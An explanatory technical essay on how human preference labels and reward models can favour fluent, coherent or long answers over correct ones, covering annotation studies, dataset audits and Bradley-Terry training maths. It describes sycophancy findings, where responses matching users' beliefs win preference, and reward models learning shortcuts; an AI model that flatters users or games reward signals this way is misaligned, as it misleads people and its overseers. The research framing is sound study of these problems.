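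Paying annotators per pair can discourage them from checking facts at length. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for each pair rated for overall quality and £0.60 for each pair checked for errors, which came to a median of over £13 an hour. A typical participant therefore spent less than a minute and a half on an overall rating, and less than three minutes looking for every type of error in two responses. The error instructions asked participants to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but someone who spent half an hour doing so on one pair would have earned £1.20 an hour.

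An annotator who can't check an answer has to rely on what is visible, and this can work well on average. Suppose each of 100 pairs has one correct response and one wrong one, and the correct response is more coherent in 80 of them. An annotator who always picks the more coherent response gets 80 labels right without checking any claims. The 20 wrong labels are the conflict pairs, in which the wrong response is more coherent.

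Adding annotators doesn't solve this, because people who rely on the same cue make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues' results show how much errors can overlap. If five people each had a 75.1% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, evidently because some sentences misled or stumped many people at once.

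### Whether expertise and time help

If the problem is that checking takes too much knowledge or time, annotators with more of either should do better. Experts and crowdworkers can give very different ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed the ratings that three experts and five crowdworkers had given 1,600 news summaries on the same scales. The two groups' average ratings for consistency with the article had a correlation of only 0.006. Yet the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, with a correlation of about 0.62 between one crowdworker's ratings and the average of the others.

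That agreement is a reason not to assume that reliable labels are correct. The crowdworkers' coherence ratings hardly matched the experts' either, at 0.040, so the mismatch wasn't limited to correctness. Their coherence ratings also varied with the article but not measurably with the system that wrote the summary, so the crowdworkers may have been responding more to the news story than to the summary. Narayanan does not identify a cause. Besides their expertise, the experts had the advantage of rating everything twice and being able to see each other's first scores before the second round.

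Experts use quick cues too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to assess legal work by an AI model. The researchers had prompted the model to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents and chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Scoring one document against a detailed rubric took them 4.73 minutes, and those scores ranked the document with the higher intended quality first only 54.2% of the time.

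The better documents were usually longer. When the team rewrote the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones, the lawyers' preference for the better documents shrank. The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preference above chance. They add that favoring length isn't necessarily a bias, because good legal work often has to cover more exceptions and details. Since the prompts varied depth and nuance as well as precision, the experiment doesn't measure how well lawyers detect false statements of law.

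Experts' labels are most useful when the question falls within their specialty. In a small exercise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed their disagreements with an AI judge over the relevance of passages in research reports. They deferred to the AI more often when the topic was further from their specialty. That may be sensible, but a label from an expert in a neighboring field may then partly reflect the AI's opinion.

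More practiced annotators check facts more accurately. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of crowdworkers after several rounds, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The average pace had also fallen to 13 sentences an hour, about half the earlier speed, so part of the gain may come from spending more time on each sentence.

Even skilled annotators with plenty of time may miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code from ChatGPT in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took a median of 50 minutes per example, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI models did. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, and then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty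 of the bugs. The bugs were harder to find than typical errors because the contractors who hid them had tried to make them hard for an AI critic to find.

### Critiques and evidence from AI

AI models can do some of the laborious checking for annotators. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) showed in an early experiment at OpenAI that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. Some of those flaws were in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

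McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out problems in code. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone because they deleted some of its mistakes. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. This is direct evidence that a real annotation process had missed errors, although the count doesn't give an error rate.

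The form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested different ways of showing its work to annotators. The table gives annotators' accuracy on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

| What annotators saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
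| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quoted evidence raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It spared people the search, but they still had to make the judgment themselves. When people were shown an AI's verdict and argument, they could skip the judgment too, and many accepted the AI's errors. An AI's explanation is itself fluent and confident, so it can mislead an annotator in the same way as the response under review.

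Once the annotators had more practice, quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and seeing the full analysis with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than they were working alone. On the full set of sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. The best result, 91.3%, came from accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the rest to people who could see its evidence.

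A cheaper measure is to ask annotators about specific errors before asking for an overall rating. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the overall ratings of people who had just checked for a list of errors followed almost every type of error more closely than the ratings of people who had not seen the list. This would help only with errors that annotators find, and crowdworkers who had the list still reported few of the factual errors.

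### When coherence is good evidence

Annotators have some good reasons to reward coherence. People have to understand an answer to use it, and a muddled explanation can leave a reader with a false belief even if every sentence is true. Coherence is also evidence about correctness. If a response contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, and an annotator can spot the contradiction without looking anything up.

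How much a cue reveals depends on who wrote the text. A person who takes care over prose may well take care over facts too. Language models can write fluently even when they are wrong, so fluency is less useful for telling their good answers from their bad ones. Assertiveness may even be misleading. In a small sample, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative responses as in cautious ones.

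Relying on coherence is reasonable for a person who needs one quick answer and usually gets a good one. It is riskier when labeling training data, because developers use the labels to teach a model what to value when coherence and correctness conflict.

### Questions of fact and questions of taste

Some labels may not record any real judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer annotation questions without a settled preference, much as they answer survey questions on subjects they have never considered. In one exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The same annotator rated this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

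Removing the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, so their inconsistency would not cancel out like random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

Consistency is a sensible test when annotators are judging values or taste. If two people prefer different poems, both can be right, and the best evidence of what each person likes is that they choose the same poem again. *Diverging Preferences* sorts disagreements between annotators into four broad classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors, of which only the last necessarily involves a mistake.

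Whether Rome lies farther north than New York is a matter of fact, so if two annotators disagree, one of them is wrong, and an atlas can show which. Consistency is much weaker evidence here than on matters of taste, because an annotator who believes that colder cities are always farther north will give the same wrong answer every time. Asking more people gives a better picture of what people like, but on a question of fact it may only measure how common a misconception is, and one person with a good source can be more reliable than a large majority.

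Annotators can also lack a settled view on a factual question because they don't know the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can reply "I don't know". Preference datasets that force a choice don't offer that option, so a guess based on the better prose enters the training data as the same single bit as a choice that somebody spent half an hour verifying.

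## Checking the labels before training

Before fitting a reward model, developers can look for patterns in the thousands of choices in a finished preference dataset. They want to know which qualities made annotators more likely to choose a response, and whether correctness was one of them.

Labels should be checked before training because bad ones can be hard to detect from the trained reward model. Wu randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, and trained reward models on the result. Wu had to swap between a sixth and a third of the labels before the average gap between the two responses' scores fell by half. With half the labels swapped, the labels were pure noise, but the scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 when the labels were clean.

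### Reading the data

The easiest check is to read some examples, starting with those that have the most extreme scores. Reading examples this way revealed a well-known error in *UltraFeedback* (2023), an open dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, writing critiques before giving scores. Developers used the dataset to train several open chatbots, including Zephyr.

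Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* describes how the company, which makes data annotation software, found the error. Its staff sorted the chosen responses by overall score and noticed that some at the top were poor. They then displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores and found highly negative critiques next to very high scores, usually the maximum of 10. The team identified hundreds of such examples and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000. They could confirm the error because each score came with a written critique to compare it with, which a bare preference label lacks.

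Argilla replaced UltraFeedback's overall scores with the average of the four separate ratings, and the chosen response changed in about half the cases. The dataset has roughly 64,000 prompts, so 2,000 faulty examples can explain only a small part of this. Most of the changes probably happened because the two kinds of score ranked responses differently, even though the same AI judge had produced both.

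The company then trained its own chatbot, Notus, the same way as Zephyr, changing only the preference data. Notus scored 91.42 on the AlpacaEval benchmark against Zephyr's 90.60, and 7.30 on MT-Bench against 7.34. The scores barely moved even though half the choices had changed, so developers who looked only at these benchmarks would have missed the error. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, was no help either, because UltraFeedback contained some of its prompts.

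Developers can also run an existing reward model over the pairs and read those where it disagrees with the label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this for several open datasets and found frequent disagreement in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. But a disagreement doesn't show whether the model or the label is wrong. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with three models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, while a model that scores safety agreed with only 45.2%. A reward model that favors fluent answers would also agree with labels from annotators who favored them, so this check can miss biases that the model and annotators share.

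### Predicting labels without judging correctness

Another quick check is to measure how well a crude rule predicts the labels. The simplest rule always picks the longer response. If it matches 62% of the labels and a fitted reward model matches 70%, the length rule accounts for up to 12 of the 20 points by which the reward model beats chance. Annotators may not have preferred length itself, since longer responses may also contain more useful information.

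Length still strongly predicts preference in recent data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote them and their position on the page. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length, but only 1.93 points higher for each standard deviation of extra lists and headings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were also longer. Preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for patient safety, so length would be a poor guide to the medical quality of those answers.

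A related check is to remove the end of each response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on responses cut to 50% or 40% of their tokens, and these models did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on the full text. Cutting to 33% or 25% lowered scores only a little more. Good openings may predict good endings, or annotators may have decided early, as the mouse-tracking study suggests. In either case, if a model can predict the labels from the first half of each response, training on them does little to teach it to find an error in the last line.

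### Finding features without naming them first

These rules test only what a developer thought to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method for finding features that nobody has named in advance.

The first step describes how the two responses in each pair differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other:

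e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

Readers can't interpret the individual numbers in e_Δ, so the team trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that must reconstruct e_Δ from a few active features. It has 32 features and uses about four per pair. Each active feature is positive if response A has more of some quality and negative if response B does.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference between the responses, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs by marking which response fits it better. The researchers discard the description if these marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values.

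Only the third step uses the annotators' labels. For each feature, the team fits a logistic regression:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The weight β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. Without ℓ in the equation, a feature that is common in long responses might get credit for their length.

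### What differs and what wins

The first two steps identify how paired responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. If both responses in every pair are polite, the labels can't show whether annotators value politeness. The third step identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response annotators chose.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend on how developers generate the responses. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those differed more in content. Developers can check how responses differ before paying for any labels. The same reasoning applies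 to correctness, because annotators cannot express a preference for it if both responses in each pair are right, or both are wrong in the same way.

The table gives some of the expressed preferences. The change in win rate is the win rate of responses with more of the feature minus that of responses with less, at equal length. A change of +19 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of comparisons and the other wins about 40.5%.

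| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chat Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a question | +7 | 24% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
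| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

These are correlations, and the short feature descriptions can be misleading. The feature for uncertainty in HH-RLHF covers both honest doubt and evasion. Annotators had good reason to dislike evasion, but a reward model trained on their choices may learn to penalize all expressions of doubt. This would worsen an existing problem, since annotators already miss more errors in assertive text.

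When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that the topic was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A political preference seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the center or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic where it is relevant.

Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chat Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory labels.

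The researchers tested whether one of the features mattered for training. In Chat Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on responses, the penalty for refusals came largely from users who preferred unsafe answers to toxic requests. The team reversed up to 1,000 labels where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly. This is stronger evidence that the feature matters than a correlation would be. Reversing labels works for refusals because developers know which answer they want and can recognize it from the text. To reverse labels that favor false answers, they would need to know which answers are false.

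### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features together predict the labels. AUC here is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model and made predictions from the full embeddings.

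| Dataset | Sparse features | Embeddings of responses | Embeddings with prompt | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.766 |

On Chat Arena, about four active features per pair predict the votes almost as well as the reward model does, but on HH-RLHF they achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF is real, but the features don't capture most of what makes its labels predictable.

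### Why the prompt added so little

Adding the prompt raised the average AUC only from 0.703 to 0.704. Such a small gain is surprising, because a response can only be correct or relevant in relation to a prompt. Movva and colleagues suggest that responses often repeat the prompt's important details. For example, a response that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals the destination and the budget.

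Their method may also have been unable to use the prompt. An appendix describes appending the prompt's embedding to the difference between the responses and fitting a logistic regression. Such a model can only add a term for the prompt:

score = w·(e_A − e_B) + u·e_prompt.

The last term can't help predict the winner, because it stays the same if responses A and B are swapped, and the team assigned the letters at random. The main text describes embedding each response together with its prompt, which would let the prompt and response interact. But a general-purpose embedding may still retain little about whether a response answers its question.

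A third explanation is that a preference for responses that fit the prompt is hard to measure from these pairs. Both responses normally address the same prompt, so they may rarely differ in how well they fit it. People do notice fit when it varies, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' test with mismatched responses.

Other studies have found that what people prefer does depend on the prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length mattered more when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that a response one standard deviation longer than the alternative was preferred 60% of the time, rising to 66% for prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one of the study's measures.

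One way to check the labels is to fine-tune the same small language model twice, once with the prompts and once with them blanked out, and compare the two versions on unseen pairs. If they perform nearly equally well, a reward model could match the labels without using the question. That would not show that the annotators ignored the questions. Removing the prompt from an already trained reward model is a separate test, which shows whether that model uses it.

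### Testing for truthfulness by name

The main limit of *What's In My Human Feedback?* is that its results can't show how much correctness matters. It filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, but kept those where it was unclear whether such an answer existed.

Removing the filter might not be enough, because the sparse features pick out differences that recur across many pairs, such as headings or a formal tone. False statements share no wording, and changing 41.9 degrees to 39.9 in an otherwise identical answer would probably change its embedding very little.

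An earlier study asked about truthfulness directly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response had more of 23 named qualities, including being truthful, well written, authoritative, and "logically sound and coherent". The researchers coded each judgment as +1, 0 or −1 and fitted

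Pr(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is the judgment and α its weight.

This equation predicted 71.3% of the choices on unseen pairs, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, responses were more likely to win if they were more truthful or if they matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. No single quality changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

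The truthfulness result is encouraging, with two reservations. GPT-4 judged truthfulness by reading the responses, so a falsehood plausible enough to mislead both GPT-4 and the annotators would count as truthful. Also, because the weights are added together, a truthful response can lose to one that is more authoritative, better written and closer to what the user believes, even if truthfulness outweighs each of those qualities on its own.

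The named features came much closer to a reward model's performance on HH-RLHF than the sparse features did. The comparison is rough because Movva and colleagues used a different measure and included the harmlessness data. Still, GPT-4 read the conversation as well as the responses, so it may have captured qualities that the embeddings missed.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read individual pairs with their labels and suggest rules, such as choosing the more polite response. The method merges similar rules and keeps those that help a language model reproduce the labels. In one test, the researchers made 30 artificial pairs whose labels favored false, useless or impolite answers. The method produced rules close to the ones used to label the pairs, so it can expose labels that reward falsehood, at least when the pattern is this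 obvious. It is less thorough on real data. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, taking ten features per method from each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed Chat Arena's preferences for Markdown and unsafe answers.

### Pairs with known answers

To find out how much correctness affects annotators' rankings, developers need pairs for which they know the correct answer. They can write these themselves and mix them into the annotators' ordinary work. The set should include conflict pairs and pairs of equally well-written responses.

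Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the misconception and one that agreed with it convincingly. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

Seeded pairs don't test an annotator's judgment if a surface feature such as length reveals the correct response. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, an annotator who knew no law could have been right 99.3% of the time by always picking the longer document, far more often than the lawyers were. Developers should make the correct response the longer one in about half the pairs, and do the same for formatting and confidence of tone. They also need enough pairs, because with 100, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

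Seeded pairs measure annotators' behavior, but not how often conflicts occur in the real data. To measure that, someone has to draw a random sample and look up the answers. If 5% of pairs are conflict pairs, a sample of 300 contains only about 15, and checking all 300 at half an hour each takes 150 hours. Developers can get a faster estimate from datasets with separate marks. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, which records which response annotators found more truthful and which they preferred overall, so developers can count how often the two differ. In HelpSteer2, they could count pairs in which one response has the higher mark for correctness and the other for coherence. Neither count includes the errors that annotators missed, which are the most worrying.

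Developers need to know both the number of conflict pairs and the share that annotators labeled correctly. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains 500 conflict pairs, and annotators chose the correct response in 60% of them. Then 300 labels favor correctness over coherence and 200 favor the reverse, a net of 100 labels for correctness. If annotators chose the correct response in only 40%, a reward model would learn from the same 500 pairs to prefer the coherent but wrong answer.

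Even when conflict pairs are labeled correctly, training on them may teach a reward model little about other pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) used the sparse features of Movva and colleagues to compare pairs that reward models learn in different ways. It found tentative evidence that models can predict the label of a conventional pair without training on it, but tend to be right about pairs that break the usual patterns only by memorizing them.

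## Fitting the reward model: how labels become scores

To fit a reward model, developers adjust its weights until its scores predict the annotators' labels as well as possible. Annotators' errors carry over into the scores, but because of the training formula, the effect isn't proportional to the number of errors. A reward model can rank every conflict pair wrongly when annotators mislabeled only about half of them. It can also lose just a few points of accuracy when 30% of the labels are swapped at random.

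### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% probability of being preferred. That probability rises to 73% for a response that scores 1 point higher than the other, 88% for a lead of 2 points, and 98% for a lead of 4.

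Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Training minimizes a loss, which for each preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. It never reaches zero, so widening the chosen response's lead still lowers the loss a little.

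The gradient of the loss determines how each weight changes. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is any property of a response that the network can compute. A training step on one pair changes a feature's weight in proportion to

(1 − p) × (feature in chosen − feature in rejected),

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. The factor 1 − p is 0.88 if the chosen response trails by 2 and 0.12 if it leads by 2, so training concentrates on labels the model does not yet predict. The other factor is positive if the chosen response has more of the feature. Nothing in the expression depends on why the annotator chose that response. Any feature that helps to predict the labels gains weight, whether it is truth, length or the number of headings.

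Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, proved what this procedure converges to in the ideal case. They assume that the annotator has some underlying strength of preference for each response and chooses between two responses in proportion to those strengths, which is the Bradley-Terry model in another form. If every possible pair can occur in the data, the best-fitting scores satisfy

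e^r(y) ∝ strength of preference for y.

In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons between numbers, a small network recovered the artificial annotator's preferences almost exactly. The theorem gives reason to trust the fitting procedure, but the procedure recovers whatever preferences the annotator has. If the annotator prefers fluent falsehoods, a perfectly fitted reward model will give them higher scores. Dumoulin and colleagues also showed that the result can be poor when annotators do not choose as the formula assumes, for instance because the data combines choices from people with different views.

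### The loss for correctness labels

For reward models trained on correctness labels, let z be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let p = σ(r(x, y)) be the model's probability that the response is correct. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is p − z, where p is the predicted probability that the response is correct and z is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Training therefore raises the scores of correct responses and lowers those of wrong ones. An individual score is meaningful here because zero corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct. Two false answers can both get low scores, whereas using them as a preference pair always trains the model to score one above the other.

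The Bradley-Terry loss is the cross-entropy loss used for correctness labels, applied to the gap between two scores instead of a single score. Both losses therefore reinforce any feature that predicts the label. Correctness labels remove the annotator's errors from the training data, but the model can still learn to rely on an easier feature than correctness if it predicts the label nearly as well. Models that predict a separate rating for each attribute, like those trained on HelpSteer2, have the same weakness.

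### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a reward model can compute only two features, each equal to 1 or 0:

score = a × correct + b × coherent.

Developers fit a and b to 1,000 preference pairs. Annotators notice a difference in correctness 30% of the time, and when they do, they choose the correct response. Otherwise they choose the more coherent response 80% of the time, or guess if the two are equally coherent. In a conflict pair, where the correct response is the less coherent one, they choose the correct response 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the time.

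| Pair | Number | Labels for the first response | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and coherent, against wrong and clumsy | 400 | 86% | 87% |
| Correct and clumsy, against wrong and coherent | 100 | 44% | 38% |
| Coherent, against clumsy but equally correct | 300 | 80% | 77% |
| Correct, against wrong but equally coherent | 200 | 65% | 67% |

If both weights start at zero, the model gives every response a 50% chance of winning. Each group of pairs pushes a weight by its number of pairs times the difference between the label share and 50%. The 400 pairs in the top row push both weights up by 400 × 0.36 = 144. The conflict pairs push correctness down by 6 and coherence up by 6. The pairs that differ in only one quality add 30 to correctness and 90 to coherence. In total, the first step pushes correctness up by 168 and coherence up by 240.

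Most of the change in the correctness weight comes from pairs that change the coherence weight just as much. The weights settle at about 0.69 for correctness and 1.20 for coherence, where the differences between the model's probabilities and the labels cancel out across pairs.

The fitted model matches 77% of the labels. No model could match more, because the annotators' own choices are inconsistent. Of the 700 pairs that differ in correctness, the model ranks 600 correctly. It gets all of the other 100 wrong, because in these conflict pairs the incorrect response is more coherent, and the model gives coherence a weight of 1.20 and correctness only 0.69. The annotators were wrong on only 56 of the conflict pairs, because they sometimes noticed the error.

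A model that put correctness first and used coherence to break ties would rank all 700 correctly, but it would match only 75.8% of the labels. Developers who compared the two models by agreement with annotators would choose the worse one.

### More pairs, better labels or better annotators

Collecting more conflict pairs from the same annotators would not fix the ranking, because 56% of the new labels would be wrong too. With 1,000 conflict pairs instead of 100, the weights become about 0.80 for correctness and 1.09 for coherence, which are closer together, but coherence still has the larger weight.

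Verifying the labels on the original 100 conflict pairs has a much larger effect. If all 100 labels favor the correct response and the other 900 stay the same, the weights become about 1.3 for correctness and 0.67 for coherence. The model then ranks all 700 pairs correctly, including the 200 in which annotators still make many mistakes. Changing 56 labels is enough to reverse the order of the weights, but developers would first have to find the conflict pairs.

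Developers could also try to improve the annotators. With no verified labels, annotators would have to notice about 48% of differences in correctness before the correctness weight exceeded the coherence weight. Most labels on conflict pairs already favor the correct response once annotators notice 37.5% of differences, but the model still ranks those pairs wrongly until annotators notice about 48%.

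This happens because the model has one coherence weight for all its pairs. It correctly learns from the 300 pairs that differ only in coherence that annotators like well-written answers, but it applies the same weight to conflict pairs. A more flexible model could learn that coherence should count for less when one answer is false, but only if it had enough conflict pairs to learn from and could recognize the false answer.

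The example makes the reward model's task easier by supplying correctness as a ready-made feature, which a real network has to compute from the text.

### Random errors and errors that follow a pattern

In the example, annotators mislabel 182 of the 700 pairs that differ in correctness, or 26%. Suppose they made the same number of errors but spread them evenly, so that 26% of the labels in each group were wrong. The weights would then be about 0.83 for correctness and 0.61 for coherence, and the model would rank every conflict pair correctly. The model's mistakes on conflict pairs therefore come from the uneven spread of the labeling errors.

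The formula shows why random errors do less harm. If annotators prefer one response with probability p and someone then swaps a fraction f of the labels at random, the preference in the data becomes

p × (1 − 2f) + f.

If labels favor one response 90% of the time, randomly swapping a sixth of them lowers that rate to 77%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 66%. The score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.20 to 1.19 and then to 0.66, but the favored response stays ahead until half the labels are swapped. With unlimited data, randomly swapping fewer than half the labels would reduce the model's confidence without changing its rankings.

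Wu swapped some of the labels in a training set of 160,800 pairs and tested the resulting reward models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The average score gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter model, and when 32.6% were swapped for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model. The DeBERTa figure is close to the result of the calculation above for a 90% preference.

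The table shows accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the predicted winner differed from that of a model trained on clean labels, and the correlation between scores and response length.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Changed winners | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 0.15 |

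Accuracy barely changed when few labels were swapped, but it fell to chance when half were. With 10% swapped, about one prediction in nine changed, but accuracy stayed nearly the same because almost as many predictions changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The correlation with length rose as label noise increased to 30%. Length is easy to measure, so a model can probably still learn how it relates to preference from labels too noisy to reveal subtler relations. The earlier figure of 0.39 for pure noise is not comparable with the 0.16 for clean labels because it is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. A model cannot learn a preference for length from random labels, so the ordering probably came from the network itself, whose internal representation of a text varies with the text's length.

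Wu then chose which labels to swap by the size of the score gap. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact and changed 23% of DeBERTa's predicted winners. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40%, almost as many as pure noise did. Annotators are most likely to err on close calls, so random swaps probably understate the harm that real errors do. These results also bear more directly on conflict pairs, which may often be close calls, as in the worked example, where the labels split 44 to 56.

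The experiment also tested best-of-N selection, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on clean labels. Selecting with a clean model raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained on pure noise did not raise it at all. The top score from every selecting model, including the one trained on noise, still rose with N, because the maximum of a larger sample is higher whatever the scores measure.

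The experiment shows that a reward model can reach respectable accuracy even when its training labels are badly corrupted, but it doesn't measure correctness directly. HH-RLHF records preferences, its original labels already contain errors, and the judge in the best-of-N test was trained on those labels.

### Right labels that a shortcut also predicts

Even perfect labels can produce a reward model that relies on coherence. If the model is trained only on the 400 pairs in which the correct response is also the more coherent one, the loss depends only on the sum a + b, so the data do not determine which weight should be larger.

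When the preferred response is both more correct and more coherent, the network and the training procedure determine how much weight each quality gets. Suppose the difference in coherence is three times as large as the difference in correctness in the network's internal representation of the responses. Gradient descent from zero then gives coherence three times the weight, so coherence contributes nine times as much as correctness to the difference in scores. As the model becomes confident, 1 − p falls toward zero and the gradient shrinks with it, so the model learns little else. It then relies on coherence as a shortcut and would misrank a pair in which the more correct response is less coherent, even though no annotator made a mistake.

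Wrong labels need to be corrected. If the labels are right but coherence also predicts them, rechecking them won't help, and developers need pairs in which the label favors the less coherent response.

Li and colleagues found that a reward model can learn a shortcut even from correct labels. They trained reward models to score image descriptions without human preference labels. In one version, the chosen response was an image's real caption and the rejected response was another image's caption, so the labels were almost always right. The model reached 99% accuracy in training, but on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of reward models that handle images and text, it did worse than before training. The researchers traced this to the model's reliance on length and style, which training had amplified.

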